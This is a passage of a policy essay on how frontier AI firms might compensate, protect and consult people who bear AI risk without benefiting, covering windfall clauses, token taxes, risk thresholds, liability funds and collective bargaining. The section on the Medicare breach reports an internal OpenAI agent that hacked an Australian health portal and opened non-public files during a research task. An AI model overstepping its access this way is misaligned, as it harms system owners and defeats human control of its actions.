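It is also about eight cents for each person now alive. A promise that costs shareholders so little can be worth much to the farmer only if it is worth far more to her than it costs them. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that it could be, because society shouldn't discount distant benefits as steeply as investors do, and because the Clause could do some good before anyone pays, for example by making people less anxious about AI. The point about discounting is fair, but a farmer who is 50 in 2026 would be 84 when the first payment arrived. And if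 she has never heard of the Clause, it can't make her less anxious about AI.

### How the Clause would bind a firm

The firm would sign the contract with a distributor, an organization that receives the money and passes it on. If the firm didn't pay, the distributor could sue. Payments in the 1% bracket would make the contract easier to enforce, because a firm that has already been paying can hardly claim that it never meant the contract seriously. They would also give the distributor some practice while the sums are small.

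A firm could try to avoid paying by moving profits to a subsidiary, so the contract should count the profits of the whole corporate group. It could also sell its AI business to a company that never signed, but the sale price would count as profit, which would limit how much it avoided paying. To avoid scaring off investors, the firm could pay in non-voting shares instead of cash and still issue new shares with a prior claim on windfall profits.

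Enforcement is a bigger problem. A company that earns 2% of world output would be among the most powerful organizations on Earth, and a charity would have to take it to court. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company should pay the charity's lawyers and give the charity access to any AI that would help the company win the case, but they don't claim this would be enough.

Firms also have less reason to sign as the windfall becomes more likely. The promise becomes more expensive, so the best time to ask them is before anyone expects them to owe anything.

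### A tax where people use AI

A government could instead require AI companies to pay. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers study a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write and that companies bill customers for. At a 10% rate, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold. The tax would apply only to sales to final customers by companies above a certain revenue.

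Companies would have a reason to underreport how many tokens their customers use, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to keep independent records. If those records are inconclusive, the tax office would charge an average amount for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model's internal workings. The record checks and average rates don't work reliably yet, and a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines might avoid the tax altogether.

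Unlike the Windfall Clause, a token tax doesn't depend on a firm's goodwill or a record-breaking profit. The money goes to the customer's country, even if the model runs in Virginia. Irwin and colleagues see this as a way to reduce inequality between countries, and it would help places like Brazil or Indonesia, which have many users but few AI companies.

A tax on AI use would help the farmer's country much less. If 100,000 of its 20 million people each spent $60 a year on AI, a 10% tax would raise $600,000, or three cents per person. The tax would raise the least money where people use AI the least, which is where most of the people who bear the risk without benefiting live.

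Rich countries could tax AI and send the money abroad, but their record on foreign aid gives little reason to expect it. Only five of 31 wealthy donor countries met the UN's aid target in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. The Windfall Clause is better for this purpose because a private contract can send money to any country. Governments with few AI users also have little power to insist on a tax. The United States threatened tariffs when European countries taxed its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues hope that groups of countries could resist such pressure together, and a group that included the EU might succeed.

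### What firms have promised and what they have paid

The charter that OpenAI published in 2018 put "broadly distributed benefits" first among its principles but gave no amount or date. OpenAI later capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first round. Anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit. O'Keefe and colleagues cited this arrangement as a precedent for the Windfall Clause.

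In October 2025 OpenAI removed the caps. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, instead received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation may well be better off with this arrangement in ordinary circumstances, since it owns part of the company whether or not investors would ever have reached a cap. But it might have received far more from an enormous windfall under the old arrangement. A promise to share extreme profits is worth little if the firm can renegotiate it once those profits begin to look possible.

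If the foundation had sold its whole stake at that price and divided the money equally, everyone on Earth would have received a single payment of about $16. It announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but gave no timetable. Its first large round of grants, in December 2025, came to $40.5 million for 208 nonprofits, all in the United States.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This could become one of the largest gifts in history, but most of that wealth is presumably in Anthropic shares, so the amount given depends on the share price and when they sell. The pledge doesn't oblige the company to pay anything, and the founders can choose causes that don't benefit the farmer.

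Free access has reached people sooner than money from foundations and founders, most of which is still to come. In November 2025 OpenAI began to give people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription that normally cost 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month. Google offered customers of Jio, India's largest mobile network, 18 months of a paid Gemini plan. Millions of people could use these offers immediately. The offers also make commercial sense, because a company wants users to form habits before its competitors reach them. A student in Pune still benefits, but when the free period ends, she has to pay or do without.

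In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million in money, technology and support to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That comes to $50,000 per clinic. This is probably the most relevant promise for someone who is offline. If one of those clinics is near the farmer, she may gain more from it than from a $31 payment.

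### When payment comes only after success

Under a Windfall Clause, the firm pays the farmer only if things go well, when she needs compensation least, and she receives nothing if the catastrophe happens.

A payment that arrives only if there is no catastrophe can still be worth having. A diver who is paid only when he returns to the surface may still find the dive worth the risk. The farmer's break-even benefit already takes this condition into account, so a large enough reward could make up for the danger, at least in expectation.

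But she gets her reward only if she survives and the firm also earns a windfall. One could reply that the danger and the windfall go together, since AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe is probably powerful enough to earn a fortune. If AI disappoints, the farmer gets no money, but she was never in much danger from it either. The reply is reasonable, and it makes the Clause look better than the 1% in the cost estimate suggests.

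A firm can create danger without making much profit. A model that helps someone design a pathogen doesn't have to be profitable, and price competition could leave several firms with dangerous models and thin margins. If ten firms race and one wins, the other nine have also added to the danger but owe nothing under a scheme that shares profits.

The better reply is to pay now. If a firm with $50 billion in revenue set aside 1% of it every year, whether or not it made a profit, it would have $500 million a year to give away. The 2 billion people who are offline would get 25 cents each, which is hardly worth the cost of delivering it. The firm could instead give $50 each to 10 million people, but most of the people in the farmer's position would get nothing.

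A firm could help more people with the same money by paying for things that many people share. A clinic with a nurse and a refrigerator helps a whole district every year, and would also help in a pandemic. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with digital infrastructure and with narrow tools for health, farming and public services, instead of waiting for everyone to agree on a global scheme. The farmer would then have received something even if a catastrophe came later.

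### A benefit she did not ask for

Suppose your neighbor keeps explosives in his shed and leaves a dozen eggs on your doorstep every Sunday. Eating the eggs doesn't mean you've agreed to the explosives, because the shed would be just as dangerous if you returned the eggs. Likewise, the farmer would face the same danger if she refused a payment from an AI firm, so taking the money wouldn't show whether she accepts the risk.

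A firm could answer that it isn't claiming she consented, and that the payment helps to create the fair system of risks that Hansson describes. This is a good answer, but it is hard to call a system fair when one side chooses both the risk and the payment, even if the payment is generous.

The recipients should help to set the terms. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting people elect some of those who distribute the windfall, or giving individuals the right to challenge its management in court. Dennis and colleagues want the intended recipients to help design any scheme, and describe a voice in AI governance as itself a form of benefit sharing. A UN report found that 118 countries were party to none of seven recent international initiatives on AI governance.

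Most of these proposals would let the farmer influence how someone spends the money, but not whether anyone runs the risk. O'Keefe and colleagues say they address who should benefit from advanced AI and leave aside who should control it. Before paying anyone, a firm could begin to close this gap by describing the danger to a random sample of villagers, including the range of expert estimates, and asking what they would want in return. If many said no sum would be enough, the firm would have learned that money can't settle their complaint.

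Recipients do better when they have something to withhold. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, observe that poorer countries have often shared their genetic resources with researchers without getting the resulting medicines. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization because companies were using them to make vaccines that it couldn't afford. Four years later, governments agreed on rules under which vaccine makers give something in return. Wiaterek and Snoeij think India might bargain similarly over AI because its market is so large. The farmer's country lacks such a market, so it would probably have to join with countries that have one.

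### When sharing adds danger or dependence

Giving more people access to powerful models could increase the danger that the access is meant to make up for. Some new users may be criminals. If sharing includes chips, data and training methods, it may also create new competitors, and Dennis and colleagues warn that more competition could lead firms to cut back on safety tests. In the worst case, these harms could outweigh the benefits.

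This is mainly an argument against sharing the most capable models. Neither cash nor a program that recognizes leaf diseases helps anyone design a pathogen, and the farmer would probably prefer either of them over access to such a model.

Dependence is harder to avoid. If a health ministry builds its clinics around one company's model, the company can raise the price, and the company's government can threaten to cut off access to win the country's support on some other matter. The US order of June 2026 cut off all users from two Anthropic models within hours. Wiaterek and Snoeij also fear that countries will have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, and that sharing will strengthen those two powers more than the recipients.

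A downloadable model would protect the ministry because nobody can switch it off from abroad, but this also means nobody could take it back from a criminal. Dennis and colleagues note that the safeguards themselves can cause resentment. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accepted restrictions that made everyone safer but also entrenched their inferior position. For tools that pose little danger, the ministry should get a copy it can keep. For the most capable models, it could ask for a long contract, a promise of notice before any cutoff, and the freedom to switch to another supplier.

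### Paying for permission

In the 1990s the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied daycare centers in Haifa, several of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents had apparently begun to see lateness as a service they could buy. A firm that pays people for bearing a risk might come to see the risk the same way.

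O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this could happen, but reply that many worthwhile policies carry the same risk and that the public should keep up its pressure on firms that sign. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Mueller and Harack (2021) use a model of competing firms to argue that the Clause could promote safer development. One reason to expect this is that a firm has less to gain from cutting corners if it must give away part of the profit. But the model describes firms that respond to incentives, while the worry is about people who feel that they have already done their share. The illustrative schedule also doesn't reward care directly, because a careful firm and a reckless one with the same profit would owe the same amount.

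A deeper difficulty is that the firm would be using the payment to justify some risk to the farmer, and she can reasonably insist on a limit to that risk. By the rule of thumb that values her life at 100 times her income, $31 a year would cover an extra risk of death of about 1 in 2,000 a year. A firm that cited the payment would have to show that its activities put her in less danger than that, and no firm can yet do so because expert estimates differ so widely.

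## What firms can do besides sharing gains

Even a firm that can't yet say how much danger it puts the farmer in could set a limit on that danger and try to stay below it. It could also help protect the institutions she depends on, warn people when something goes wrong, accept liability for harm, and give her a say in its decisions. Profit sharing would pay her if AI succeeds, while most of these measures are for cases where it goes badly.

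| Measure | Claim it answers | Does it reach people who are offline? | Can one firm do it alone? | How could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on the risk | Lower risk; a justification | Yes, it protects everyone | Only for its own part of the risk | Read the published limit and repeat the safety tests |
| Defensive help | Lower risk | Yes, through lenders and clinics | Yes | Count the repairs that institutions install |
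| Warnings | Lower risk | Only through governments, radio or local staff | Yes | Compare the dates of discovery and notice |
| Liability | Compensation for harm | Yes, if somebody can claim for them | Yes, up to what it can pay | Read the contract and the fund's accounts |
| A say | A say | Only if someone visits them | Yes | Compare people's objections with the firm's published replies |

### A limit that someone with no benefit could accept

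A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. These limits protect people who live near a plant equally, whether or not they buy its electricity.

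Frontier AI firms have mostly used *capability thresholds* instead. A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. If tests show that a model can do it, the firm has to add safeguards. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but a firm that uses only capability thresholds never has to say what chance of killing the farmer it would accept.

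A person who gains nothing from AI would reject any risk of catastrophe if she weighed only her own gains and losses. But a limit of zero would also ground every airplane that flies over people who gain nothing from the flight. She could more reasonably accept the limit that already protects people in her position from other industries, such as villagers who live beside a nuclear reactor.

A limit based on total costs and benefits can be far looser. In the earlier example, the investor gains 10, the translator 2 and the farmer 0, and each loses 100 in a catastrophe. The total stays positive as long as

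(1 − p) × 12 − p × 300 > 0,

which holds for any probability *p* below about 3.8%. That is almost 400 times the British ceiling, although the comparison is loose because 3.8% is a one-time risk and the British figures are yearly. If the benefits to the investor and the translator were ten times as large, the limit based on totals would rise to about 29%. The farmer's limit would stay the same, because nothing in her life would have changed.

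In its 2018 AI principles, Google said that where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues call this a very vague risk threshold. The threshold also compares total benefits with total risks, so it doesn't require that the people at risk receive any of the benefits.

A limit on individual risk should protect the most vulnerable people, not just the average customer. In the earlier example, a pandemic kills 2% of people like the translator and 5% of people like the farmer. To keep the translator's yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, the chance of such a pandemic must stay below 1 in 200 a year. To give the farmer the same protection, it must stay below 1 in 500. American oil and gas facilities already have to meet stricter limits for vulnerable groups in schools, hospitals and prisons.

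The British limit applies to each nuclear plant, and few people live near several of them. The farmer, however, is exposed to the risk from every frontier firm at once. If ten firms each imposed a 1 in 10,000 risk on her, her total risk would be about 1 in 1,000. A fair limit would therefore have to cover the whole industry, and no single firm can decide how to divide it among them.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), frontier AI developers still decide what risk to accept mostly through capability thresholds. Many also rely on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, and they choose different baselines. Neither method gives special weight to people who gain nothing from AI. Using marginal risk can even hide the danger to them. If a firm's baseline is a world in which its rival has already released a similar model, the firm can report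 that its own model adds almost no risk, and the rival can say the same about its next model.

The way a firm defines serious harm can also favor richer people. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The farmer's death would count as much as anyone's, but most low-income countries produce far less than hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so an attack could ruin her country's economy without reaching the financial threshold.

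A firm could use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. It would first decide, for example, that its models may not add more than 1 in a million to the farmer's yearly risk of dying in a pandemic. It would then map the ways a model could contribute to a pandemic, estimate which abilities would push the added risk above that limit, and treat those abilities as its capability thresholds. It would base daily decisions on tests for those abilities.

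The weak point of this procedure is its estimates, which are very unreliable, and a firm that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions rather than settle them, and they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the thresholds. Publishing a limit would still be useful. An outsider such as the farmer's government can hardly say at present which number it disagrees with, but it could then object to the limit itself or to a step in the reasoning behind the estimate.

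### Defensive help for institutions that serve the poor

A firm can also make the farmer safer by strengthening the organizations she depends on. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organizations a powerful tool for finding software flaws. Anthropic intends to extend the project to many more places and to shift its support from finding flaws toward getting repairs written and installed.

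Anthropic already sells Claude Security, which uses its public models to scan a company's code and suggest repairs. A lender with one IT employee may not have time to act on the suggestions, so an AI firm could pay for engineers as well as the software. If 20 engineers cost $50,000 each per year and each looked after ten lenders, $1 million a year would cover 200 lenders.

The same approach works for pandemics. A laboratory that spots an unusual disease early, or a store of masks at a district clinic, protects people from a pathogen whether or not anyone used AI to design it. The farmer can benefit without internet access, and only the country has to give the firm permission. Outsiders can count masks and installed repairs much more easily than they can check an estimate of catastrophic risk.

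Defensive help does little against extinction or a permanent loss of control, and it can end when the firm loses interest. ICTworks' *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage. One Does Not* raises this second problem about OpenAI and the Gates Foundation's program to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics. Nothing in the program's documents covers who will pay for the computing after 2028, whether patients' data will leave the country, or who will own a model that a health ministry has adapted. A lender that built its security around a firm's free scanner would have the same worry, so a firm should promise support for a fixed period and give notice well before it stops.

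### Warnings, and what happened with Medicare

On June 18, 2026, OpenAI was internally testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own. The agent was assigned to research public spending on medicine and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and found a way to make the server follow its instructions without a password.

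Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent opened non-public files, obtained a list of others, and created a small test file on the server. The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

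The delay upset the Australian government more than the damage did. OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11 and reported it on September 10, 84 days after it happened, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). OpenAI therefore took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to tell Australia. It said it spent those 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", in an explanation quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

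Some delay to check the facts is fair, since a false alarm wastes people's time. It is less clear why OpenAI needed a month to say even that something might be wrong. It sent its warning at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox where the public reports security flaws. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, so the government caused part of the delay.

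OpenAI might well have sent the same email to a country with less leverage, though nobody outside the company can know. An email takes little effort, and OpenAI says it notified the organizations concerned. The larger difference would probably have been in what happened next. Australia has security staff who check that inbox daily, experts who could test the flaw, and an intelligence agency to help investigate. Its prime minister complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a senator's request later made the emails public.

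The farmer's government may have none of these. If nobody read the email, the flaw would go unfixed. If somebody did, the government might still have to accept OpenAI's account of what the agent had done. It would also be less likely to get an apology or a change of policy. A warning is less useful to a country that can't check it or act on it, even if every country gets the same one on the same day.

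Without waiting for a law, a firm could promise to send a first notice within 72 hours of finding evidence of a breach, even if it must correct the details later. European law already gives companies 72 hours to tell regulators about many breaches of personal data. The firm could also keep an up-to-date contact in every country, telephone if nobody answers, and offer to pay for an independent expert where the government has none. After an incident, outsiders could compare the date the firm found the evidence with the date it sent the notice. Unreported incidents would be harder for them to detect, which is a good reason to give outside evaluators access to the firm's internal records.

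None of this reaches the farmer directly. She doesn't need to hear about a software flaw, because she can't repair a server. But if a firm learned that someone was using its model to prepare a pathogen, she would need to hear about it from a nurse or on the radio, in a language she speaks. The firm can't deliver that warning itself, and a health ministry can only do so once the firm has alerted it.

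### Liability without fault

Space law already treats bystanders differently from participants. Under the Space Liability Convention (1972), a country that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground or to aircraft in flight, however careful the country was. If the satellite hits another country's satellite, the launching country pays only if it was at fault.

The difference makes sense because countries with satellites endanger one another and have all chosen to take part, while someone whose roof is hit by a satellite has done neither. This is close to Fletcher's idea of reciprocal risk. It would also be harsh to make the victim prove that an engineer in another country made a mistake, since she has no access to the engineer's records.

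The Convention also excludes foreigners who are helping to operate the satellite, or who are near the launch site at the launching country's invitation. But it excludes all of the launching country's own citizens, even those with no interest in space, and they have to rely on national law. Protection also doesn't depend on whether someone benefits from satellites. A Canadian who watches satellite television every evening has the same protection as one who has never owned a television. So the treaty supports special protection for people who don't take part, but not for non-beneficiaries in particular.

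Canada has made the only claim under the Convention so far. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over the north of the country. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and some were radioactive enough to kill. Although Canada was rich and had an embassy in Moscow, it had to wait months for answers. It complained that the Soviet Union had given no warning and had answered urgent questions late and incompletely, according to the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981).

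The search and cleanup cost about C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6 million, which covered only costs beyond what it would have paid its staff anyway and included no interest, according to *After the Fall*, an analysis in the *McGill Law Journal*. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without expressly admitting legal liability. Canada therefore recovered about a fifth of what it had spent, three years later, although the rules were supposed to restore it to its earlier condition.

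The farmer would face further obstacles under a similar treaty for AI. The Convention lets countries bring claims, not individuals, so she would depend on her government to act. If the two countries couldn't agree, either could call for a three-person commission, but its decision would be binding only if both had agreed to that beforehand. A poor country that relies on American aid might decide not to press a claim.

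A frontier firm could remove some of these obstacles by itself. It could sign a binding promise to pay bystanders for catastrophic harm without requiring proof of fault, and agree that they may sue it in their own countries' courts. Users would keep their ordinary rights if the chatbot gave bad advice. For a pandemic, the translator should count as a bystander too.

Someone would still have to show which firm's model caused the harm. One of the fragments in Canada had Cyrillic letters on it, but a pathogen wouldn't carry the name of the model that helped design it. If the people who made it had used three chatbots, each firm could blame the other two. When two launching countries jointly cause damage, the Convention lets the victim claim the full amount from either and leaves them to divide the bill. Firms could agree to the same rule, though a careful firm would hesitate to accept liability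 for a careless one's mistakes.

### When the firm can't pay

Liability is supposed to make firms careful as well as compensate victims, but it is less effective at making them careful when the possible harm exceeds what they can pay. Suppose a firm has $1 trillion and runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of doing $13 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $13 billion, but the firm can't lose more than its $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $2 billion to remove the risk. In practice it would have even less to pay victims with, because its shares would probably collapse after the disaster.

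A firm that caused human extinction would pay no damages, because no courts would be left to order them. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed, as a partial answer, making firms pay extra damages when they cause a smaller harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe. Firms would then pay for some of the larger danger before a catastrophe happened. This works only if smaller accidents come first and victims can prove them.

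Insurance helps with medium-sized harms. Insurers have a reason to inspect a firm and charge it more if it is careless, so the premium gives outsiders some idea of the danger. American nuclear plants must carry private insurance, and if an accident costs more than this covers, all the plants' operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to around $16 billion. The law that requires this coverage also limits what the operators owe, so beyond that sum the victims depend on Congress. An AI catastrophe could cost far more, and insurers have no past cases to base a price on.

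A firm could also pay into a compensation fund before any disaster happens. If trustees outside the firm held the money, it would still be there if the firm went bankrupt. The fund could pay out as soon as a pandemic reached a certain size, without waiting for anyone to prove who had caused it. Unlike a share of the profits, it would pay survivors after a disaster.

The conditions for payment need to be set carefully. The World Bank set up an insurance scheme of this kind for pandemics in 2017. It released about $196 million to poor countries in late April 2020, weeks after the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. Money that arrives late buys little when every country wants the same vaccines, so it would be better to spend part of an AI fund beforehand on clinics, disease monitoring and food stocks. That part would no longer be compensation, but it might prevent some of the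 deaths that the fund would otherwise have to compensate for.

### A say for people who are offline

A firm that wants to hear from the public usually starts online, because that is quick and cheap. In 2023, for example, Anthropic used a website to have roughly 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. If it did the same in a low-income country, about two-thirds of the population couldn't take part because they are offline. Giving extra weight to answers from poor people with phones wouldn't fix this, because they may differ from their offline neighbors in ways that matter, such as whether AI has ever helped them.

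Reaching people in person is harder but possible. Afrobarometer, an African research network, regularly interviews people face to face in their own languages across most of the continent. If each interview cost $100, interviewing 5,000 people would cost $500,000. People also need time to understand a danger they have never heard of, so a firm might pay some of them to meet for several days and question experts who disagree with each other.

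A firm could at least publish such a group's objections and answer each of them before a major release. It could also let the group postpone a release once for three months, or give it a seat among the people who decide whether a model is safe enough. A veto would probably be too much, since a few hundred villagers have no more right to decide for humanity than a few executives do. Outsiders could check whether the firm ever changed a plan because of an objection, and if it never did in five years, the consultation was probably for show.

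### Countries that look like bystanders

The farmer's government might achieve more than she could. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, argue that countries in the Global South have more influence over catastrophic AI risk than most researchers assume. Three of their reasons concern how companies build AI:

- Some of these countries have supercomputers or data centers on which a company could train a dangerous model. India, for example, had built 18 supercomputers under a national program.
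- Companies train chatbots partly on ratings by human workers, and much of that work can take place in these countries.
- Developers there can adapt models that others release openly, and might make them more dangerous.

In each case the national government can set rules. For instance, Abungu and colleagues suggest requiring developers who adapt the most advanced open models to assess the risks and report any problems to a public agency.

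Their remaining reason is diplomatic and relies on history. Developing countries helped create the UN's trade and development body and won a rule that it decide by consensus, which gave small countries an equal voice. Before the Paris climate agreement of 2015, India insisted that rich countries make the largest cuts in emissions, and the agreement included that principle. When HIV was killing large numbers of people in South Africa and Brazil, developing countries argued that public health mattered more than drug patents, and the African Group got the issue onto the world trade system's agenda.

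These cases show that countries without much power can change international rules. They are weaker evidence about AI, because only a few companies in two countries build the most capable models, while every country burns fuel. Abungu and colleagues also consider that developing countries might come to see highly capable AI as crucial to their growth and use their influence against safety rules, much as India defended its need for coal.

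The countries they discuss most, India and Singapore, are also not much like the farmer's. Leverage varies widely even within Africa. South Africa holds about 88% of the world's reserves of platinum-group metals, which chipmakers need, and has the continent's largest data center market, according to *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused* (Adams, 2026). Adams calls South Africa an exception and says most African countries will never have its bargaining power as a customer. *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* (Sidney, 2026) warns of "governance without power". Many African governments already have rules that apply to AI, but companies can ignore those rules unless the government controls something the companies need, such as a large market.

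Smaller countries could gain leverage by bargaining together. An ICTworks article argues in its title that twenty finance ministers have leverage that one lacks. *The Essential Convergence* (Strategic Foresight Group, 2026) points out that most AI rules apply to the companies that build and supply AI. Governments that buy AI could also put pressure on those companies through their purchasing.

Governments in low- and middle-income countries buy about $5.4 trillion of goods and services a year, according to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* (2026). AI is only a small share of that so far, but at 1% it would come to $54 billion a year. That total includes China, which has its own AI firms and would be very unlikely to join. At the same rate, a government that spends $2 billion a year in total would spend $20 million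 on AI, which a frontier firm could easily do without.

Governments that buy AI as a group could require prompt warnings, liability without fault and a published risk limit from any firm that wants a contract. The farmer would gain from all three even if her village never used the product. But the governments might prefer to ask for a discount, which would not reduce the danger. They would also have to stay united when a supplier offered one of them a special deal. Adams reports that Huawei has been selling a Chinese AI model with its own cloud services in Africa, in some cases for over 90% less than competitors charge. A health minister with a small budget would find it hard to refuse such an offer for the sake of a safety clause.

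### If rivals are less careful

Firms have a serious objection to acting alone. If a careful firm slows down, its customers and investors may move to a less careful one, which could leave the people who receive none of AI's benefits in more danger.

Whether a careful firm's delay leaves the farmer less safe depends on how much riskier its rivals become. Suppose the careful firm creates a 1% risk of catastrophe and its rivals together create another 1%, for a total of about 2%. The careful firm halves its own risk by waiting for better tests. If its rivals take over some of its business and their risk rises to 1.3%, the total falls to 1.8%. If their risk rises to 1.6%, the total rises to 2.1%, and the farmer would have been safer if the careful firm had carried on. A firm that argues against waiting because its rivals would take over should therefore explain why it expects them to add more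 risk than it removes.

The objection also applies to some measures much more than to others. Sending a warning within 72 hours, paying engineers to protect small lenders, and interviewing 5,000 people while training is still under way all give rivals a negligible advantage. Liability could drive away investors, but mainly if they think a disaster is likely. Only the risk limit could force a firm to hold back a valuable model for months, and it would also help the farmer most.

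In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but it did not commit to a slower pace. Altman agreed that month that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

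Even leaders who wanted a slower pace presented it as something firms should do together, which supports the objection. But a commitment by one firm led its main rival to make the same one within days, which is evidence against it. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. If those concerns were the real reason for the delay, a firm can sometimes wait on its own.

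Public statements are weak evidence of what firms will do. A leading firm may also favor a coordinated pace because it would keep smaller competitors from catching up. One way to test a firm's support for a coordinated pace is to ask for a conditional promise, such as holding back its next model for three months if two named rivals do the same. The firm would lose nothing if the rivals refused, and if they accepted, none of the three would fall behind the others.
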